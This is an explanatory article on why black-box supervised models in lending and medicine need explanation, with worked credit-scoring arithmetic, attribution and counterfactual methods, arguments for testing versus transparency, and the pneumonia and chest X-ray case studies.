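# Why Black-Box Models in Healthcare and Finance Need Explanation, and What Transparency, Understandability and Accountability Mean

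## What is a black-box supervised model, and what counts as explaining it?

Supervised machine learning derives a rule for prediction from past cases with known outcomes. A bank, for example, has records of which borrowers defaulted on old loans, and a hospital has records of which patients later fell ill. A computer uses such records to produce a model, a function that scores people whose outcomes are not yet known. Some models are short enough to write on a card, while others contain thousands or millions of numbers. A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because it is secret, too complex, or both.

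Explainable artificial intelligence is a research field that tries to give people some understanding of such models. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2021) reviews the field's methods. It starts from the common demand that decisions based on black boxes, above all in healthcare and finance, become more "transparent, accountable, and understandable". Writers often treat these three adjectives as interchangeable, but they describe different requirements. Distinguishing them requires some precision about what a model is and what it means to explain one.

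### From examples to a model

Each past case consists of features, which are recorded facts such as income or blood pressure, and a label, which is the outcome to predict. In Burkart and Huber's notation the features form a vector x, the label is y, and the model is a function h with h(x) = y. If y is a category, such as default or repayment, the task is classification. If y is a continuous quantity, such as the size of a loss, the task is regression. Training is a search through a set H of candidate functions for the one with the smallest average error over n examples:

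h* = argmin over h in H of (1/n) Σ S(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

S measures the error on a single case, for instance the squared difference between prediction and truth, and "argmin" selects the h that makes the average error smallest. For most complex models, this search has no exact solution, so the computer finds a good approximation.

The learning algorithm is the procedure that does the searching, and the model is the function it ends with. A short, published algorithm can produce an enormous model, so someone who has read every line of the algorithm may still have no idea why one applicant got a high score. The model also depends on its training data, which can be vast. Upstart, an American lending company, reported in its *2025 Annual Report* that its training data contained more than 100 million repayment events.

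An invented lender makes this concrete. It scores applicants on three features: credit utilisation (the percentage of their available credit that they are using), the number of missed payments on file, and annual income in thousands. Training has produced this model:

log-odds of default = −3.0 + 0.025 × utilisation + 0.9 × missed payments − 0.02 × income

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Statisticians call a model of this form a logistic regression. Take an applicant with 80% utilisation, one missed payment and an income of 40. Utilisation adds 2.0, the missed payment adds 0.9 and income subtracts 0.8, so from the starting −3.0 the applicant reaches a log-odds score of −0.9. A score z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so this applicant's probability of default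 is 28.9%. The lender refuses anyone whose probability exceeds 20%, so it refuses this applicant.

Someone at the lender chose the 20% limit, which is not part of the formula. A lender willing to take more risk could use the same model with a 30% limit and grant the loan.

The error in logistic regression is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If this person had been one of the past borrowers in the training data, this penalty would be 1.24 if they defaulted and 0.34 if they repaid. Training adjusts the formula's four numbers to minimize the average penalty over all past borrowers, regardless of how easy the model is to follow.

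This model is easy to interpret because each further missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.9, about 2.5, for every applicant, whatever else is in their record. Lenders have long valued that property. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) write in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* that logistic regression had become the industry standard by the 1990s, partly because people can read its coefficients directly, and that nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending.

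### What changes with boosted trees or a neural network

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether utilisation is above 70% and, if so, whether there is a missed payment. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds a number. A single small tree is as readable as the loan formula. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors and adding a fraction of its output to the running total. Chen and Guestrin's *XGBoost* (2016) describes a widely used system in which the final prediction is the sum of the numbers from all the trees.

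If the lender replaced its formula with 500 such trees, each up to six tests deep, the model could have up to 32,000 leaves, or 64 per tree. A clerk could still trace the refused applicant through every tree and add up the 500 numbers to get the correct score. But the clerk wouldn't know how utilisation affects the score, because it appears in hundreds of tests and its effect in each depends on the tests around it.

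Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compare boosted trees with a conventional scorecard, which is a logistic regression on banded features. The scorecard gives 85% utilisation the same value in a fifteen-year credit file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent late payments. Boosted trees can treat the two files differently. That may well be a better way to judge risk, but the lender loses what Kanziga and colleagues call the coefficient table, which it could hand to a regulator.

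A neural network presents the same difficulty for a different reason. With one hidden layer of 100 units, it computes 100 different weighted sums of the features, applies a non-linear function to each, and takes a weighted sum of the results. For the lender's three features, that requires 501 numbers, compared with four in the formula. A hundred of those numbers multiply utilisation, so no single one gives its effect. Networks used in practice are usually far larger.

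Lenders accept this because complex models often predict somewhat better. Kanziga and colleagues report that XGBoost beat logistic regression by about 0.056 AUC on a Taiwanese dataset of credit defaults, and by about 0.019 on East African survey data used to predict who has a bank account. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) summarizes a decade of credit benchmarks as showing that tree ensembles beat neural networks on typical credit data, and beat logistic regression by a real but modest margin. Results vary more on other kinds of tables, and *TopBench* (2026) reports that no single family of models does best on all of them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that on structured data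 with meaningful features there is often no significant difference between complex and simple models.

These models are widely used. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) describes tree ensembles as a standard choice for data in both healthcare and finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found gradient boosting in 32% of all reported uses of AI. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 46% said they only partially understood the technologies they use, largely because they had bought models from outside suppliers. Complexity is therefore not the only reason a model can be hard to understand. Rudin also counts a proprietary function as a black box, and by that standard even the four-number loan formula is a black box to an applicant who is not allowed to see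 it.

### A formal scheme for explanations

Burkart and Huber define two subsets of the candidate functions H. B contains the black-box models, such as neural networks with one hidden layer, and I contains the interpretable or white-box models, such as decision trees of depth three. They write b for a model from B and w for a model from I.

The border between B and I is less sharp than the notation suggests. Under the definition that comes with the notation, a model is interpretable when its target group understands it in its entirety, so whether it belongs to I depends partly on who is in that group. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it a convention to count decision trees and linear regression as transparent and random forests and deep networks as opaque. A scorecard with 900 features would count as transparent by that convention, but hardly anyone could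 hold it in mind.

Next comes the piece of machinery that does the explaining, which they call an explanator:

e: (X → Y) × (X × Y) → E

X is the set of possible feature vectors, Y the set of possible outputs and E the set of possible explanations. The explanator takes a model and some data and returns an explanation, but makes no predictions itself. Even an interpretable model needs an explanator, because somebody has to extract the information a person wants from the model. For the loan formula, this can be as simple as copying out the weights, which requires no data.

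Burkart and Huber say that an explanation should be comprehensible to humans, but their formula does not require this, or require the explanation to be true of the model. A function that returned "insufficient creditworthiness" for every refusal would satisfy the formula. The definition specifies only what kind of object an explanation is, so the explanation's quality has to be tested separately.

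The scheme is based on three distinctions. An explanation can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single prediction. Interpretability can be built in from the start (ante-hoc), or a separate method can explain the model after training (post-hoc). Some post-hoc methods draw the explanation directly from the black box, while others first fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. These distinctions give five routes, one built-in and four post-hoc, shown here for the invented lender.

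| Route | Scope | What the lender would do |
|---|---|---|
| Train an interpretable model | Global | Keep the loan formula and publish its weights |
| Explain a black box directly | Global | Plot the boosted trees' average predicted risk against utilisation |
| Fit a global surrogate | Global | Train one small tree to copy the boosted trees' scores for all applicants |
| Explain one prediction directly | Local | Tell the refused applicant what change would have reversed the result |
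| Fit a local surrogate | Local | Fit a simple formula to the boosted trees' scores for applicants much like this one |

Burkart and Huber say that a local explanation holds for a case and its close vicinity. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines that vicinity as every point within a distance r of the case. A local explanation is then a simple model that stays close to the original model throughout the vicinity, and a global explanation is one that does so over the whole region where people intend to use the model. Someone has to choose r and decide how to measure distance, for example how much a missed payment counts compared with a thousand in income. Different choices can give the same applicant different explanations.

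Some local explanations give a condition that is enough to determine the outcome. In an example from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), an applicant's income explains a decision because the model will probably make the same decision for any applicant with that income, whatever their age.

According to *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026), post-hoc methods dominate current practice because many of them work on any model without changing its internals. The Bank of England survey is consistent with this. It found that 81% of the firms using AI applied some explanation method, and 64% used SHAP, one of the two attribution methods described next.

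### Attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for one prediction. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It generates many altered copies of the case, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

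*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. These averages add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

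For a linear formula with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average applicant used 30% of their credit, the refused applicant's 80% utilisation would contribute 0.025 × (80 − 30) = 1.25 to the log-odds. A different average would change this figure even if the applicant and the model stayed the same, which matters when a lender must rank its reasons for a refusal.

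A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a black box. Fitting one uses the earlier training formula, with the black box's output b(x) in place of the true label y.

w* = argmin over w in I of (1/|X|) Σ S(w(x), b(x))

Here X is the set of cases on which the surrogate should imitate the original model, which is the whole training set for a global surrogate and the neighbourhood of one case for a local one. S now measures disagreement between the surrogate and the original, so a low average means high fidelity. Fidelity is separate from accuracy, so a surrogate that perfectly copies a bad model has perfect fidelity and predicts defaults just as badly. In practice a surrogate does not copy the original perfectly, since, as Rudin points out, the original would then be unnecessary.

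LIME is both a surrogate method and an attribution method, because the shares it assigns to features are the weights of a small local model. SHAP is harder to classify. Burkart and Huber list Shapley values among direct explanations of a prediction but SHAP among local surrogates. Both labels are defensible, because Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation of a prediction as a model.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. In the fixed form given by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, it states that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those variables had had other specified values and everything else had stayed the same. If the refused applicant had 60% utilisation, with the same missed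 payment and income, the log-odds would be −3.0 + 1.5 + 0.9 − 0.8 = −1.4, the risk would be 19.8%, and the lender would grant the loan.

Finding this out takes only a second run of the model with one input changed, so the method works on 500 trees as well as on a formula, even if the model is secret. Wachter and colleagues prefer counterfactuals that change as little as possible. The tipping point for utilisation is about 60.5%, so 60% is close to the smallest change that works. Other changes also work. Raising income from 40 to 65 brings the log-odds to the same −1.4, and a clean payment record would cut the risk to 14.2%. The applicant can pay down a card, might be able to earn 25,000 more, and cannot undo a missed payment. For that reason, Wachter and colleagues think several counterfactuals often help more than the single nearest one.

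All these methods describe the model, not the world. The score falls at 60% utilisation, but this does not show that paying down a card makes anyone more likely to repay. It also does not show that the lender was right to refuse at 80%. That would take a justification, meaning reasons why the decision is right under some rule or norm. An explanation that satisfies an analyst may also mean nothing to the applicant. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, separates what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand.

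Transparency means that facts about a model, its data and its use are available for inspection. Understandability is the degree to which a particular person can grasp how a model works or why it gave an output. Accountability means that a person or institution must explain and justify their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences.

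## Why is accurate prediction not enough?

Training only minimizes a model's average error on past cases. The lender or hospital that uses the model has other goals too, such as treating people fairly, avoiding rare disasters or finding out what causes an illness. A model can predict accurately and still fail to meet these goals, and its accuracy will not reveal the failure. This is the general argument for explanation. Critics answer that careful testing can mostly replace explanation, and that people already rely on drugs, and on one another, without knowing how either works.

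### Incomplete problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness. They call a problem incomplete if the formal statement the computer works on leaves out something that matters.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. The invented lender's formula gives the refused applicant a 28.9% probability of default. Nobody knows whether this person would repay, but the lender can check that figure against how often borrowers with the same score default, which should be about 289 in every 1,000. If the lender also wants its refusals to be fair, its training formula is incomplete, because it penalizes wrong predictions but has no term for unfairness. The lender may be unable to say exactly what that term should be. More data would improve the risk estimate but would not supply the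 missing term.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and validated it so well in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Burkart and Huber compare collision avoidance with a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Engineers can describe precisely what a collision-avoidance system has to do, and one that avoids collisions well enough meets all its requirements. The criminal risk tool should also conform to human ideas of fairness and ethics. These are subjective and hard to formalize, and measuring the tool's accuracy cannot show whether it conforms to them.

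High stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. The aircraft system is exempt from explanation even though a mid-air collision can kill hundreds of people.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five ways a problem can be incompletely specified. Scientists who want knowledge from a model cannot fully specify what would count as knowledge. Engineers who want safety cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Even a model with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a test set of 10,000 cases covers less than 1% of them. Developers who want to prevent discrimination can protect the groups they think of, but may discover other biases only afterwards. They may also design a clinical system around a stand-in for the real goal, such as lower cholesterol, without considering whether patients will keep taking the treatment. Finally, two well-defined goals such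 as privacy and accuracy may conflict, and nobody may know in advance how much of one to give up for the other.

They call explanation one way to make the effects of such gaps visible, which leaves room for others. They also point out that researchers have formalized some notions of fairness and privacy and can now pursue them without interpretability. The need for explanation therefore shrinks as people learn to specify what they want.

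### When the training goal differs from the real one

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes a similar argument based on how models are evaluated. The usual performance measures need only a model's predictions and the true labels. If people also ask for an interpretation, they must want something those measures leave out. Lipton gives the example of a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality, although developers typically cannot optimize directly for ethics or legality.

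The training formula shows where the mismatch can enter. The error measure S may leave out harms that matter, such as unfairness. The label y may be a stand-in for the real outcome, as when a lender records only defaults within two years. The training cases may also differ from the cases the model will meet. The lender knows how its past borrowers behaved but not how the people it turned away would have behaved.

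Using a model can also change how the people it scores behave. Lipton discusses the credit scores of FICO, an American company. People can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before, which leaves their ability to repay unchanged. The invented lender's formula has the same weakness. If the refused applicant owes 4,000 on a card with a limit of 5,000, utilisation is 80%. If the card company then raises the limit to 8,000, utilisation falls to 50%, the log-odds to −1.65, and the estimated risk from 28.9% to 16.1%. The lender would now grant the loan, although the applicant's debt and income are the same.

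A test on old records would miss this weakness if few past borrowers had tried the trick. Anyone who read the formula could predict it, but applicants could also use the formula to exploit it.

### Eight reasons for wanting an explanation

Burkart and Huber list eight reasons for explainability, five of them from Lipton. They present all eight as reasons to explain, but some are addressed by explaining a single case, others by knowledge of the whole model, and others by ordinary testing.

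| Reason | What people want | What would provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | To know a model's strengths and weaknesses before relying on it | Mostly testing |
| Causality | To learn what produces the outcome | Knowledge of the whole model, followed by experiments |
| Transferability | To know how the model will behave on unseen data | Testing in the new setting, or knowledge of the whole model before such a test is possible |
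| Informativeness | To know whether the model serves its real purpose | Testing in actual use |
| Fair and ethical decisions | To check that decisions meet ethical standards | An explanation of the single case for the person affected, and testing across groups |
| Accountability | To have decisions explained and justified | An explanation of the single case, and somebody who must answer for it |
| Adjustment | To correct the model or add expert knowledge | Knowledge of the whole model |
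| Proxy | To judge qualities that nobody can measure directly | Mostly knowledge of the whole model |

Trust is the reason people most often give for wanting explanations. But Lipton notes that if trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. Trust can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and that depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only where people fail too, nothing is lost by handing over control, but if it fails on cases that people find easy, there is reason to keep a person watching. A hospital can find this out by comparing the model's errors with its doctors' errors, without knowing how the model works. Testing may still not make some people feel as comfortable as understanding the model would.

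Burkart and Huber define informativeness as knowing that a system serves its real-world purpose, which a trial in actual use could establish. Lipton uses the term to mean that a model should give a human decision-maker useful information, and compares a bare prediction to an adviser who answers a student's question about where to publish by naming one conference. A diagnostic model would tell a doctor more if it pointed to similar past patients, which requires explaining the individual case.

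Checking whether a model is fair takes more than one kind of evidence. Suppose the lender refuses 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another. Each refused person might receive a sensible explanation that mentions missed payments and high utilisation, but none of these explanations would show the difference between the groups, which a simple count would reveal. To find out which parts of the model produce the difference, the lender would have to examine the whole model. This fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's hypothesis that global explanations matter for science and for detecting bias, while local ones matter for justifying a particular decision.

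Explanation is least useful when the reason for wanting it is to find causes. Burkart and Huber say that a list of important features conveys a sense of causality. This sense can be wrong, because a model learns associations, and an unrecorded third factor may cause both the feature and the outcome. Lipton's examples are more careful: a simple regression might reveal a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer, which would give researchers a causal hypothesis to test.

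The strongest reasons to look inside a model are the need to adjust it and the use of explanation as a proxy for qualities that can't be fully measured. Testing can show that a model fails on some group of patients, but a doctor has to find the faulty part before correcting it. The proxy role is the same as the incompleteness argument: if a quality such as safety can't be fully measured, nobody can write a complete test for it.

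### The case for testing instead

Medical practice is hard to reconcile with the view that people should rely only on what they can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

Treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory held that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not take them. If well-run trials are more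 reliable than the theories behind treatments, a hospital might reasonably judge a model as it judges a drug, by whether it works for a stated purpose.

Choosing a less accurate model for the sake of interpretability can also harm patients. If 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, a black box that finds 93% of them misses 14, while a simpler model that finds 90% misses 20. Choosing the simpler model leaves six more sick patients undiagnosed, so whoever chooses it has to explain what patients gain in return. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that prioritizing it may be a "lethal prejudice". Lipton, who takes demands for interpretability seriously, warns that the wish for transparent models may be a concession to institutional biases against new methods. The objection about lost accuracy does not apply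 where a simple model predicts equally well.

A hospital that took the comparison with drugs seriously would run a trial of the model in clinical use, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, while a test on stored records measures only whether predictions match labels. Unlike a pill's chemistry, a model's inputs also vary between hospitals, because they depend on how local staff examine patients and fill in records.

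Durán and Jongsma (2021) give the most developed version of the argument from reliability in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*. Their position, which they call computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by an AI system because the system has a good record, even if nobody can retrace the calculation.

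Four kinds of evidence can establish such reliability. Developers can check the system's results against known solutions and experimental data. They can run robustness analyses, which show whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification. They can also look at the successes and failures of earlier implementations, and draw on expert judgement, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine.

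Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency doesn't solve the problem it is meant to solve, because if a second algorithm explains the first, people need a reason to believe the second. It might leave out relevant variables or group cases misleadingly. If it needs an explanation too, people also need a reason to believe that explanation.

This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, because someone has to check separately that they are faithful to the model. It does not work against the lender's four-number formula, because the formula a person reads is the one that computes the score. Durán and Jongsma are also less hostile to transparency than their argument suggests. They propose it as an additional indicator of reliability, and at one point call it necessary though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

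Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is an important black-box problem. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes them poor tools for solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. On this view, interpretability is a means to ends such as justification or avoiding discrimination, and people can reach those ends in other ways. For example, an auditor looking for sex discrimination could compare refusal rates for men and women, or change the recorded sex in thousands of files and rerun the model.

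This is sound advice for goals that people can measure, but it helps less with goals they can't yet define. Fairness is difficult even after people have defined it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, cite research showing that many formal definitions of fairness conflict with one another. An auditor can measure each kind of fairness, but someone still has to choose which definition to use.

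*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) also criticizes vagueness but proposes a different solution. Researchers should find out what information each group of people needs and specify that need formally, so that they can judge whether an explanation is correct. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to prove that such a specification captures what people wanted, and recommends that teams from several disciplines and professions seek agreement on it. Explanations can therefore be incomplete too, because a method can fully meet its specification and still leave out what a patient or borrower needed to know.

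### What a test can miss

Suppose a model makes no serious error in 10,000 test cases. A statistician can then be 95% confident that its true rate of serious error is below about 3 in 10,000, provided that future cases come from the same population as the test cases. That may no longer be true if the model is used in a different hospital, or after a recession or a change in treatment, and nobody could detect the difference from the old test result.

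Durán and Jongsma accept that a system's reliability depends on where it is used. They note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Each hospital should therefore test the system again and keep monitoring it, but monitoring finds a problem only after some people have been harmed, and only if their outcomes become known. Our lender will never learn which of its refused applicants would have repaid. Someone who understood the model might notice in advance that it relies on a pattern that won't hold in the new setting. They might also miss it, so understanding the model can supplement a new test but not replace it.

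Justified belief is also not enough to justify action, as Durán and Jongsma themselves insist. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Two doctors can fully believe the prediction and still act differently. One gives antibiotics immediately for safety, while the other waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between belief and action.

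### Are people held to a lower standard?

Zerilli and colleagues think people demand more openness from machines than they have ever had from one another. Loan officers may be swayed by an applicant's clothes and grooming. The reasons judges give may be rationalizations that hide their real motives, even from themselves. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of a witness's credibility. Psychological research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors in similar ways.

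Zerilli and colleagues mainly object to the demand to see a model's inner workings. In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that nobody asks a judge to describe the relevant brain cells. People explain their decisions by naming a few important factors, and a machine's explanation should work at the same level, for instance by giving the weight of each factor or the change that would have led to a different result. They argue that the standard of explanation should depend on the stakes of the decision and be the same for people and machines.

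Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and object only to making it a right to technical detail. On their view, the applicant is still entitled to an explanation of their own case. Their position is less convincing for someone who has to repair a faulty model, because a short list of factors may not be enough to locate the fault.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that even if machines are as transparent as people, that does not make them equally safe to use. People's hidden mental processes evolved slowly, are much the same from one person to the next, and lead to prejudices that others have learned to expect. Opaque models change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. These models may discriminate in new ways, and the discrimination may be hidden in new ways, so Hill concludes that they should meet a higher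 standard.

Hill's argument is strong for a new kind of model or one that its owner keeps retraining, but weaker for a model that has stayed the same for years. Such a model can be more stable than any loan officer, and an auditor can test it on a million invented applicants, which would be impractical with a person. Hill shows that opaque systems deserve extra scrutiny when they are unfamiliar, and testing can provide some of that scrutiny.

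### Reasons owed to the person affected

Another argument for explanation would apply even if the model had no faults. Müller (2025) says in *Deep opacity in AI* that when a bank rejects someone's credit card application and the applicant asks why, they want a justification in terms of reasons, not just a causal account. Statistics about the model's average performance do not provide that justification.

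Suppose the missed payment on the refused applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name, and the applicant would have got the loan without it. The model has processed a false input correctly, so no test of the model would reveal the mistake. The applicant could find it immediately if the lender said that a missed payment had counted against them, but not if the lender cited only "insufficient creditworthiness". Lipton therefore suggests that a useful explanation must contain claims that a person can show to be false, along with some way of getting the decision changed if they are.

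Even with such an explanation, the lender still has to defend its policy of counting missed payments. Müller doesn't ask for full transparency. How much justification people want depends on the context and the stakes. They want it from the humans who use the system, and those users should be able to explain the decisions they based on it.

The demand for reasons is easier to meet in some settings than in others. A doctor who uses a model's prediction can discuss the available treatments, their risks and the patient's own values, and Durán and Jongsma argue that the patient needs this discussion more than an account of the algorithm. A lender that refuses everyone with a risk score above 20% decides by the score alone, so the only reasons it can give for a refusal are the reasons for the score.

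### When validation is enough

Testing alone is enough if the people who use a model can measure everything that matters about its results, the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on, users keep learning the true outcomes so they notice when it starts to fail, and nobody is owed reasons for an individual result. Sorting mail by postal code meets all these conditions. A model that detects skin cancer in photographs can come close, because laboratory tests can confirm the diagnosis and a doctor still discusses treatment with the patient. But it would need new tests before a clinic used it with different cameras or on patients whose skin tones were rare in the original test.

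In consumer lending, the argument for explanation is strong even if the model is very accurate. The lender doesn't see whether refused applicants would have repaid, cannot fully specify what counts as fair, and makes decisions that people have good reason to question. In the United States, the law also entitles them to specific reasons.

In medicine, the answer depends more on the particular use. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it might prevent a model from working on new patients or prevent doctors from making good decisions with it. Either danger is a reason to want an explanation, but whether a given explanation reduces the danger also has to be tested.

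## What goes wrong in healthcare when nobody can see how a model decides?

Several clinical prediction models did well on their developers' data but turned out to have serious faults. In the best-known case, which concerned pneumonia, researchers found the fault by reading a model. In most of the others, they found it by testing the model at another hospital or comparing its scores with patients' outcomes.

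### Asthma and the pneumonia models

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, and on one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to try on patients.

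The reason came from a less accurate model in the same project, made of readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that kept their death rate low.

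Testing accuracy on past data could not have exposed this. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% matches the records, so it gets a lower average penalty on these patients (0.20, using the penalty that logistic regression is trained with) than a model that predicts 20% (0.29). The model that would send them home therefore scores better, and a bigger test set would only make that result more certain, since the patients in it received the same care. The hospital wanted to know who would die without admission, but its records only covered deaths after the care patients actually got.

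The researchers inferred, without seeing it directly, that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule, because the rule-based model had. They knew how to fix this, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could change. The problem was caught before any asthmatic patient came to harm from it.

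Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the score, where logistic regression would have a single weight. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can look through all 56 terms as pictures. The arithmetic is as simple as in the loan formula. The baseline risk is about 10%, a log-odds of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which takes an otherwise average patient to a risk of about 23%.

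The new model found the asthma pattern again. Its curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that this is also because such patients receive earlier and more aggressive care. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana gave heart disease as another example. The 1990s researchers had missed chest pain and heart disease because their rule-based model had no rules about them. Reading a simple model alongside a black box therefore gives only partial protection, because the black box may have learned patterns that the simple one did not.

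The curves also exposed faults in the data. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

None of this reduced accuracy. The GA2M reached an AUC of 0.857 on the pneumonia data, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a black box that averages many trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it nearly matched the best black box. But the GA2M for that task had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with predictions for three patients instead of going through every term. An error like the asthma rule would be much harder to spot in a model of that size.

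Finding the error is also not enough to determine the correct risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for editing such models and uses it to remove the effect of asthma. It calls this edit conservative, because asthma should arguably raise the risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing feature closely correlated with asthma and retraining, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. If the new feature were the intensity of treatment, a hospital could use the model to estimate each patient's risk under ordinary care. This would work only if the records included enough asthmatic patients who had received ordinary care.

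In either case, the correction depends on what doctors already know. They noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted their training. They could have missed a false pattern that sounded medically sensible, however many times they read it.

### Chest X-rays and hospital markers

A network that reads X-rays has no list of named features for a doctor to check, so researchers have had to find its errors in other ways. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York came from patients with pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health and at Indiana University.

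A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The difference in pneumonia rates between the first two institutions explains much of the 0.931. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every National Institutes of Health image, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn where an image came from, since a separate network identified which of the two institutions it came from with more than 99.9% accuracy.

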